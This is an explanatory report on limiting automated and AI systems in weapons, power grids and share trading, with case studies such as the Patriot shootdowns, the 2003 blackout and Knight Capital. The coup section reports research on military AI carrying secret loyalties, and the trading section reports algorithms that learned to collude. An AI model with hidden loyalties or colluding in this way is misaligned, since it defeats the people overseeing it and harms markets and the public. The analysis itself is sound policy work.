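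Outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. That could mean no proposal had met the criteria for review, or that officials had granted waivers. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons were subject to review.

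The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, so software that recommends targets to a person may be exempt from the review, even if its recommendations largely determine who gets attacked. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software linking sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right.

### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the 2023 directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

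Congress has considered firmer rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the review into law. It would also require weapons to have a means of human intervention, a fail-safe that enables manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

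In April, the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. Such systems would move humans from being in the loop to being on the loop. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This can be consistent with the doctrine, because the Pentagon was describing current practice rather than future systems.

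The United States also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the target for an initial operating capability. The Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise the command, while National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* maintains that the president can create it under existing law, though some of its planned buying powers may need legislation.

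The command's job is to get large numbers of cheap unmanned systems into use quickly, and the announced plans don't change who approves a strike. But Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports that Hegseth said the military would test autonomous systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat. The directive requires the senior review before a weapon enters operational use. If commanders call a combat deployment a test, it may be unclear whether the review should already have happened.

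### Patriot and Lavender

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait hit a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Britain's Ministry of Defence later found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad and that the Tornado's friend-or-foe signal had probably failed. The battery's crew was also waiting for communications equipment that could have shown them more of the surrounding airspace.

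On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), officers saw a false missile track and ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a separate order. Nobody meant to approve this shot, whereas in the Tornado case a person had approved the shot but had little basis for questioning the software.

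In 2005, the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same campaign, or more than 4,000 for every missile engaged. As with nuclear warning, real threats were so rare that even a low error rate mattered. The board wanted operators to have more control, because the military had trained them to trust the software. US Senator Gallego (2026) has asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including strikes based on AI targeting recommendations.

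The most disputed recent case concerns Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects, citing interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew from a sample check that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

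If that error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could check the whole list in about 206 hours. Such a check could catch a woman the software had wrongly marked, but it would miss almost every wrongly marked man.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders have not been able to check either account. Records of how long analysts spent on each name, what they looked at and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the dispute. The records in the Senate draft would cover the data and logic behind a selection, but they would also need to show what the person did with that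 selection.

### The case for autonomy

Jamming is the most immediate reason to let weapons act alone. A drone that needs a pilot's approval in the last few seconds of its flight becomes useless when the enemy cuts the link. In Ukraine, this has led developers to add software that can keep a drone on a target after a pilot has chosen the target. Such a drone can still be semi-autonomous because the pilot makes that choice, so jamming is a good argument for automating the strike but a weaker one for automating the choice of target.

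The case for automatic firing is stronger in missile defence. A missile that appears 25 kilometres from a ship and travels at 300 metres per second arrives in about 83 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who approves each interception separately has about eight seconds for each, even before allowing for the interceptors' flight time. It makes more sense for the officer to switch on an automatic mode with narrow limits, much as engineers set a power line relay in advance.

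Autonomous weapons might also make fewer mistakes than soldiers. A drone has no life to protect, so it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier might shoot. To show that a particular weapon does better, a military would have to compare it with soldiers in the same conditions, including against an enemy trying to fool its sensors.

### Escalation and capture

Two automated forces could start fighting before either government has decided to. For example, if rival navies both programmed their patrol drones to return fire, one drone could mistake a collision for an attack and shoot, and dozens more could join in within seconds. Nobody would have the power to halt both navies the way a stock exchange can halt trading in a crash. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, though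 one game cannot show how likely this is in reality.

A navy could reduce the danger by letting its systems shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while requiring a person's approval to attack the ship that launched them. This keeps most of the speed that missile defence needs. The rule works less well if the attacking ship is about to launch again, and commanders would probably press for an exception.

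An enemy can also capture an autonomous weapon and copy it. Iran obtained a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011 and later displayed drones it said were based on that model. Software is even easier to copy, and whoever copies it can remove the limits on targets and areas. The directive requires protection against tampering, but this may only delay a skilled opponent. Human Rights Watch says the United States also loses exclusive control over autonomous weapons once it exports them.

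### Soldiers who can refuse

An approval step cannot stop the person who gives the approval, but a ruler who wants to turn the army on the public also needs many soldiers to cooperate. When hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this dependence, because a leader with enough loyal AI systems might need very few people. They also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into military AI, so that it appears to serve the state but would help that person take power.

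One loyal officer could approve every strike by a thousand drones, so keeping a human in the loop would not solve this problem. Protection against a coup depends on how many people a ruler needs and how independently they decide. Suppose a coup needs ten units and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But a thousand drones running the same software will probably all obey or all refuse.

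However, refusal by soldiers is an unreliable safeguard. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, and his army took part in the crackdown under other officers. In Chile in 1973, the military itself carried out the coup. Real units also do not decide independently of one another, since soldiers watch what others do. Soldiers have also committed massacres that a machine with well-designed limits might not have committed.

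These cases show that refusal often fails, but it may still have value. A ruler who cannot predict which units will obey has a reason not to give the order, and historians can rarely count orders that were withheld for this reason.

Davidson and colleagues propose designing military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. That would help against a ruler who cannot alter the software. It would also give the machine some authority over its commander, and a mistaken refusal during an enemy attack could lead to deaths. The White House memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but leaves open what they should do if the person at the top gives an unlawful order. A simpler limit would be to require human crews for armed operations inside the country, where forces are less likely to need autonomy because of jammed communications or missiles that must be intercepted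 in a split second.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

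Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents. A proposal by seven countries to start treaty negotiations failed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* notes that the convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement.

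The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Like the US exemption for defensive systems, this proposal treats attacks on objects more leniently than attacks on people, but it would ban the weapons that target people. The spoken understanding between Trump and Xi, reached two days before the conference ended, contains no comparable rule.

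In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations on an instrument. Supporters could pursue a treaty outside the convention, where no single country would have a veto. They could then agree on stricter rules, but the treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

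## Setting limits in power grids and industrial control

Most of the actions that keep a power grid running, such as line protection, happen automatically, without human approval. Operators step in for switching, repairs and emergencies. People therefore control a grid by choosing its settings and handling the exceptions. A limit on AI has to protect human control over both, since an AI that can change the settings of every relay has more power over the grid than one that can open a single circuit breaker.

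### Four layers of control

| Layer | Typical time | What acts | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection | About a tenth of a second | Relays and circuit breakers | Settings and tests |
| Frequency control | Seconds to minutes | Generators, batteries, automatic disconnection of customers | How much reserve to hold, and when disconnection starts |
| Dispatch | About every five minutes | Software that schedules power stations | Limits, inputs and overrides |
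| Switching and restoration | Minutes to hours | Operators and field crews | The actions themselves |

Frequency control shows why approval is impossible in the faster layers. A grid's frequency, normally 50 Hz in Europe and 60 Hz in North America, falls when customers use more power than generators supply. Just after a power station fails, it falls at a rate of

f₀ · P / (2 · H · S),

where f₀ is the normal frequency, P is the lost power and S is the total capacity of the generators still running. H is the number of seconds for which the spinning machines could supply their full output from the energy of their rotation alone. Suppose a 50 Hz grid with S = 30 GW and H = 4 seconds loses 1.5 GW. The frequency falls by about 0.3 Hz per second. Continental Europe starts to disconnect customers automatically at 49 Hz, which this grid would reach in a little over three seconds if nothing else responded.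 Other generators normally respond in time, but an operator could not.

People have more time to correct dispatch, but they rarely check each schedule. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, coordinates about 1,250 generating units. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most pricing anomalies in its real-time market came from faulty data entering the dispatch software, and that some problems could go undetected for over six months. Automated dispatch had problems with bad inputs well before anyone proposed using modern AI models for it.

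### Three blackouts

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint US-Canadian task force found that alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had failed at 2.14 pm and that the operators did not notice for more than an hour. Between 3.05 and 3.41 pm, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected. Other companies phoned to warn of trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not realise how weak their grid had become. Just before 4.06 pm, a relay disconnected a fourth line because its heavy current and low voltage resembled a short circuit. The failure then spread across eight states and Ontario in about seven minutes.

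The operators had the authority to prevent this, but they did not know they needed to act. The task force concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line disconnected could have averted the wider collapse, which interrupted 61,800 MW. An AI model that sorts alarms could also leave operators unaware that they need to act by hiding the important alarms, even if it had no access to any breaker.

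On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. They used stolen credentials to open breakers through the companies' own control software, so a rule that only operators may open or close breakers would not have stopped them. They also disabled communication equipment at substations, which kept operators from closing the breakers remotely. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. They could do this because the breakers worked without software and the companies still had people who knew how to operate them. A company that hands routine switching to an AI could gradually lose both the manual controls and the people who know how to use them.

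When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, the final collapse was too fast for anyone to stop. The official European investigation, by a panel of grid operators and regulators, describes a chain of disconnections caused by high voltage. In the preceding half hour, operators had damped two oscillations by reconnecting lines and reducing exports to France, but these measures also raised the voltage. At 12:32:57, large generators began to disconnect, and more than 2,000 MW was lost within about 20 seconds. This raised the voltage further, more generators disconnected, and by 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the large generators began to disconnect, both countries' grids had collapsed.

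Disconnecting a power station can protect its equipment but endanger the rest of the grid. The Spanish government's investigation found that some plants disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed them to. People could have made the collapse less likely by checking the plants' disconnection settings beforehand or scheduling more plants that could hold the voltage down, but an approval step during the 27 seconds of the collapse would not have helped.

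### AI in control rooms in 2026

Utilities' day-to-day use of AI is mostly to predict demand and decide which equipment needs maintenance first (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). Outputs that are uneven or impossible to audit have held back wider use. One expert told Wilden's publication that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". If so, they would also struggle to prove that an AI had stayed within its authority.

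ERCOT has deployed models that forecast the energy stored in batteries and the demand of large flexible users, from two hours to a week ahead. At the time of its 2025 review, it was still developing a tool to find pricing errors and only considering whether to use language models to suggest emergency actions, such as cutting off customers.

Assistants for operators are mostly at the demonstration stage. EPRI (2026), the US power industry's research institute, has presented one that answers questions about alarms in plain language. It keeps operational data separate from the language model, which EPRI claims eliminates hallucinations (plausible but invented outputs). Even if that is true, the model could still misunderstand an operator's question and give the right answer to a different one.

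The US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is working with Amazon on tools that could help operators plan power shutoffs during wildfires or keep electricity flowing in a hurricane. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that they will test the tools in the laboratory's research control centre. The department's Genesis Mission also funds AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). These research awards do not show that any utility has given an AI control of its switches.

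Some AI works more directly with equipment. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* notes that grid operators already use it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. It also describes AI that controls heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of a bitterly cold week in Europe, this technology more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%.

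Building controls are easy to overlook in a list of an AI's powers because grid companies don't operate them. Suppose one supplier's software manages 300,000 buildings that each use 10 kW. A faulty update that switched them all off would remove 3 GW of demand at once, equal to the largest sudden imbalance that continental Europe's grid routinely holds reserves for. The supplier would have gained authority over the grid simply by adding customers, and a limit on control-room AI would not apply to it.

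RAND also ran thousands of power-grid simulations and found that the grid's overall performance began to decline as more operators used AI. Operators without AI struggled to understand the others' unexpected decisions. These were simulations in a working paper, so the size of the effect on a real grid is uncertain. But they suggest that a company can set sensible limits on its own AI and still face problems caused by a neighbouring company's AI.

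### What nine security agencies recommend

Nine security agencies in seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, wrote the most detailed official advice, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It covers grids, water plants, factories and other users of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that control physical processes.

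The agencies sort AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard way of dividing an industrial network into levels:

| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and moving parts | Supplying data to train models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Early warnings of equipment trouble |
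| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Maintenance predictions and advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents that improve business processes |

They write that predictive models are typical of levels 0 to 3 and language models of levels 4 and 5. This describes common practice and does not forbid using language models at levels 0 to 3. The level is also a poor guide to how much authority an AI has.

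**Data should flow out of the control network.** The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. Where data has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfers. An intruder who takes over the AI then has no direct route to the breakers. Adding a return path later would remove this protection, so new connections should require a fresh rating.

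The agencies advise companies to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop. This advice stops short of a ban and leaves each company to decide how much is acceptable. The agencies warn that an AI that directly influences control can cause problems that escalate before operators notice. Where an AI updates the control logic itself, they suggest safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or points at which a person has to intervene.

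Any process that uses AI should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual operation. The agencies want companies to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be to trigger the switch. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. An annual exercise with the AI switched off would test both the fallback and the staff's ability to run equipment manually, as the Ukrainian crews did.

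The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", where safety means physical safety. That rules out letting a language model decide when to shut down a turbine, but other cases are less clear. For example, opening a power line to allow a repair is routine unless it overloads another line. The agencies also worry about false information reaching the person who decides, so a company can't satisfy them just by having the language model only advise an operator.

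A company may also acquire AI without asking for it, because some OT devices now come with AI built in. Some of these devices need an internet connection. The agencies recommend contracts that require suppliers to disclose such features and let the operator disable them. Otherwise, a routine equipment purchase could open a path into the control network that the company had tried to keep closed.

Following the document is voluntary. CISA and its partners state that it imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law. It amounts to a more practical version of the bounded deployment that Thapa and colleagues recommend.

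### A switching recommendation based on stale data

Suppose three identical lines, A, B and C, together carry 900 MW into a city with no other supply. Each can carry up to 500 MW. A repair crew wants to take line C out of service, and the operator asks an AI assistant whether that is safe.

The assistant has no access to the control network. It reads a copy of the grid data that the network sends out every five minutes, and the latest copy shows 300 MW on each line. The assistant calculates that A and B would carry 450 MW each without C, and recommends opening C. But line A disconnected two minutes ago, after the network sent that copy, so B and C are already carrying 450 MW each. If the operator opens C, all 900 MW will move to B, which is 180% of its limit. A relay will disconnect B to protect it, and the city will lose power.

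One-way data transfer keeps intruders away from the breakers, but it contributes to this mistake because the assistant works from a copy of the data that can be out of date.

In a harder version of the case, the live data is wrong too. The equipment that reports on line A has frozen, so the operator's screen still shows A in service and carrying 300 MW. The possible safeguards perform differently in the two versions:

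| Safeguard | Only the assistant's copy is old | The live reading for A has frozen too |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no switching rights | Stops the assistant acting, not the operator | Same |
| The operator checks the live screen | Works if the operator looks at line A | Probably fails |
| Advice expires when any line changes state | Works | Fails, because no change is visible |
| Software simulates the action using live data | Works: it shows 900 MW on B | May fail: it can still show 450 MW on A and B |
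| Software compares flows into the city with demand | No help: 0 + 450 + 450 = 900 | Works: 300 + 450 + 450 = 1,200, not 900 |
| A crew confirms that A is in service | Works, but slowly | Works, but slowly |
| The relay on B | Saves the line, not the city's supply | Same |

Removing the assistant's switching rights prevents the blackout only if something else stops the unsafe command. The best candidate is a simple program inside the control network that blocks the command unless it passes both the simulation and the comparison with demand. Neither check uses the assistant's reasoning, so a more persuasive assistant could not get an unsafe action past them. Engineers can also test the checks easily by feeding in old or frozen readings and seeing whether the program blocks the switch.

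The operator still needs a way to override the block, because in an emergency the sensors may be faulty and the action may be urgent. Software that prevents an operator from opening a line can also cause harm. A second person could authorise the exception after a crew has confirmed the state of the lines by phone. That would take minutes, which is acceptable for a repair but may be too slow if a line is about to fail.

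### Gaps in the binding rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines. One standard that took effect in 2018 addresses two of the problems above by requiring grid operators to have procedures for handling poor-quality data and a monitor that alerts them when their alarm software has failed. Such rules apply whether or not a company uses AI, and following them could help catch some AI failures.

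NERC's cybersecurity standards may currently restrict AI more than any rule about AI does. ERCOT says the standards limit its use of cloud computing, and that NERC may need to revise some definitions to accommodate cloud services. Many of the most capable AI models run in the cloud, so the standards keep them away from critical control systems. But the standards are meant to protect computers from intruders. If NERC relaxes them to make cloud services easier to use, companies could connect far more capable models without anyone having decided how much authority those models should have.

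NERC has published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, but it is not binding. NERC also has a project to write standards for what it calls computational loads. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) describes the project's purpose as dealing with the risks from large new users of electricity, such as data centres. The project concerns AI as a customer of the grid, and a standard on how much power a data centre may draw would not determine whether an AI may switch power lines.

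EPRI has started *SAFERai.power* to fill part of the gap. It proposes a common way to evaluate AI by its use, the consequences of failure, its autonomy and its operating context. The plan includes a risk framework, evidence templates and an open-source assessment tool. T&D World lists more than 25 founding members, including NERC, several grid operators, Microsoft and Nvidia. If the members agree on what counts as evidence, utilities could compare suppliers' claims more easily. However, NERC's membership does not make the framework mandatory, and companies that sell or want to use AI will help decide how strict it is.

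The *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026), from the Energy Department's Idaho National Laboratory, has organisations choose engineering, operational and governance safeguards according to the consequences of failure. An AI that predicts maintenance needs would therefore face lighter controls than one that can open a breaker.

Local distribution grids, which deliver power from the high-voltage network to homes and businesses, mostly fall outside NERC's standards. In the United States, state regulators oversee them. This is a serious gap, because intruders attacked distribution companies in Ukraine in 2015. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York audited utilities' use of AI and cited a risk in "growing dependency". A state regulator could start by requiring utilities to report which AI systems can change a switch or a setting, and how long they could operate without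 those systems.

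## Setting limits on automated trading

In August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Normal high-speed trading is also too fast for people to approve each order, so, as with a power line relay, they set limits in advance and other software enforces them.

### Five kinds of limit

These are the main limits on US share trading:

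| Limit | What it does | Who or what triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade check | Blocks an order that is too large, duplicated or far from the market price | The broker's software |
| Capital or loss limit | Blocks new orders once positions or losses pass a set amount | The broker's software or risk managers |
| Kill switch | Cancels open orders and blocks new ones | Staff at the trading firm, its broker or the exchange, or their software |
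| Price band | Blocks trades too far from a stock's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge | The exchange's software |
| Market-wide halt | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% | Automatic, under rules the exchanges share |

A broker can check only its own orders, but an exchange can respond when many firms together move a price. The decision to close the market for longer is reserved for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The SEC can suspend all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, but only if the president does not object.

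Stopping automated trading can cause harm. If a firm has bought shares but not yet sold the futures meant to offset them, a kill switch that blocks the second trade leaves the firm exposed to a fall in prices.

### The Flash Crash

The CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities, give the official account of the crash of 6 May 2010 in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). In *The Flash Crash* (2010), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote the report's main findings and add their own analysis of the trading records.

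At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of S&P 500 futures, in the form of 75,000 E-mini contracts. Its selling algorithm targeted 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose software can buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers but soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. They traded about 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

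All this trading raised the volume without bringing in lasting buyers. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times the level earlier in the day. Because the fund's algorithm sold in proportion to volume, it could sell faster as buyers were disappearing.

By 2:45:28 pm, the E-mini had fallen 5.1%, and standing orders to buy it had dropped to less than 1% of that morning's level. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

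Many individual stocks kept falling after the pause. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2.40 pm. Some firms had entered placeholder quotes that they never expected anyone to accept, as low as a penny or as high as $100,000. The SEC later banned such quotes and introduced price bands for individual stocks, as SIFMA (2020), the US securities industry's trade body, explains. The existing market-wide halts did not trigger that day, according to Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

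Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the 2010 flash crash but made it worse, partly by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. A person was in charge at the fund whose algorithm was selling, but controlled the selling mainly by choosing the algorithm's settings. A minimum price or a cap on contracts per minute would have limited the selling without anyone having to watch it.

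### Knight Capital

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) contains the findings on Knight, which settled the case without admitting or denying them.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's share orders to the market. Nobody checked the eighth, which still held an old function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg originally stopped trading when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades and never retested the rest. When customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the setting switched Power Peg on, and it kept trading after the orders had been filled.

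A Knight Capital server turned 212 customer orders into millions of trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

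People had chances to prevent this. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the positions growing when trading began, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made those servers malfunction too.

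A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages about $10 million a minute, so an automatic stop set at $20 million would have halted trading after about two minutes. This estimate is rough because $460 million was the final loss on the positions, not a running total from that morning.

A limit on positions could have taken effect even sooner. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where they built up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders.

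| What stops the trading | Time to stop | Unwanted positions by then |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million position limit | Under a second | $2 million |
| $200 million position limit | About 80 seconds | $200 million |
| $20 million loss limit | About 2 minutes | About $290 million |
| Knight's staff (actual) | About 45 minutes | $6.65 billion |

The first three rows assume that positions and losses grew steadily, which the failed repair makes unlikely. A $2 million limit might have interrupted legitimate business, since the account held positions from several sources. But even a limit 100 times higher could have prevented most of the damage. A market-wide halt probably would not have helped, because Knight was buying almost as much as it was selling.

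### What the rules require of people

The SEC's Market Access Rule was already in force when Knight's software failed. It requires brokers with access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication. The rule doesn't require anyone to approve individual orders, but the broker's staff must document the controls and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify annually that they comply.

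Knight had done much of the paperwork. Its initial review checked that existing controls worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order-sending software malfunctioned. Its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, wording that the SEC attributed to a drafting error. Even a correctly worded certificate would have offered little protection if the person signing it did not know that the $2 million limit could not stop an order.

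The EU gives people more specific duties, mainly under MiFID II, its financial markets law, and a 2017 regulation. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and any substantial update. Traders and a separate risk team must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. Firms also need a kill switch that can cancel all their open orders, and compliance staff must be able to use it or reach someone who can. Firms must assess their systems every year and tell regulators that they use algorithmic trading.

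Such alerts, and clear instructions about when to disconnect, would have helped Knight's staff. But even with an alert after five seconds, someone still has to decide whether to stop a system that may be working properly. At Knight's average rate, each minute of hesitation would have added about $150 million to its positions.

### Do halts calm markets?

The five-second pause during the Flash Crash is the best-known evidence that short trading pauses help. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME has an interest in that explanation, but Kirilenko and colleagues also favour short pauses, followed by an auction to restart trading. An auction collects everyone's orders before setting a price, so traders gain less from getting out ahead of others. The timing of the recovery suggests that the pause helped,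 but we can't tell from one episode what would have happened without it.

Halts can also hasten selling. A trader who expects the market to close may sell early to avoid being unable to sell later, which pushes prices towards the threshold. This is known as the magnet effect. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt when a leading share index moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index fell 5% within about 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% within a minute or two. Regulators suspended the system that day and acknowledged a magnet effect, though investors had other reasons to sell, including a falling currency.

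The US thresholds are further apart. In March 2020, the S&P 500 triggered the 7% halt on four days but never fell as far as the 13% threshold. This is some evidence that the halts did not start a rush to sell, but the central bank was also intervening, and the index still closed 12% down on one of those days. A brief halt with plenty of room before the next threshold seems safer than one with a full-day closure just beyond it.

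### What learning systems add

Unlike the mutual fund's algorithm, which followed a rule its owner could read, a model that learns to trade from data may find strategies that nobody wrote down. In a 2024 speech, Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system, warned that such models are hard to predict. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2024), he also warned that an unconstrained pursuit of profit could lead to collusion or destabilise markets.

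Capping each firm's sales does not prevent many firms from selling at once. Suppose 100 firms each cap their AI's sales at $50 million an hour, and each AI has a 10% chance of selling that much in a given hour and otherwise sells nothing. Average total sales are $500 million an hour, whether or not the AIs act independently. If they do, the chance that total sales exceed $1 billion in that hour is less than one in a thousand. If all the firms use the same model and it reacts identically everywhere, there is a 10% chance that they sell $5 billion in that hour, with every firm still within its cap.

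In simulations, algorithms have learned to collude without being told to. In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning algorithms set prices in a simulated market for goods. The algorithms could not communicate, but they learned to keep prices high, typically earning 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs too, then gradually raised them again. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds in a stable setting, so it may happen less readily in real markets. Later simulations by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that AI traders can also learn to collude, by trading less aggressively on what they know.

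**Strategies nobody can explain.** In Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall said that traders may not fully understand their own trading models, but that heads of trading would still be responsible for them. Size and price checks work even when nobody can explain the strategy. But collusion could consist entirely of small orders at ordinary prices, which would pass every check in the first table. An exchange or regulator would be more likely to detect the collusion because it can compare orders from many firms.

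There is much less evidence about large language models. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the British and German central banks are testing them as portfolio managers in a simulated market. According to a BIS outline, the researchers plan to compare the models with agents that follow simple rules, look for causes of correlated behaviour, and examine whether the models amplify stress. The project was still under way in November 2026.

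### What financial authorities want

The Bank of England has become more concerned about AI in financial markets. In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By March 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, on which Hall sits, expected the risks to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

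Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, went further in June, saying that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*. Euronext carried a news report that the Bank is considering circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Such a switch would need clear rules about who may use it, since a mistaken halt could leave innocent investors unable to trade.

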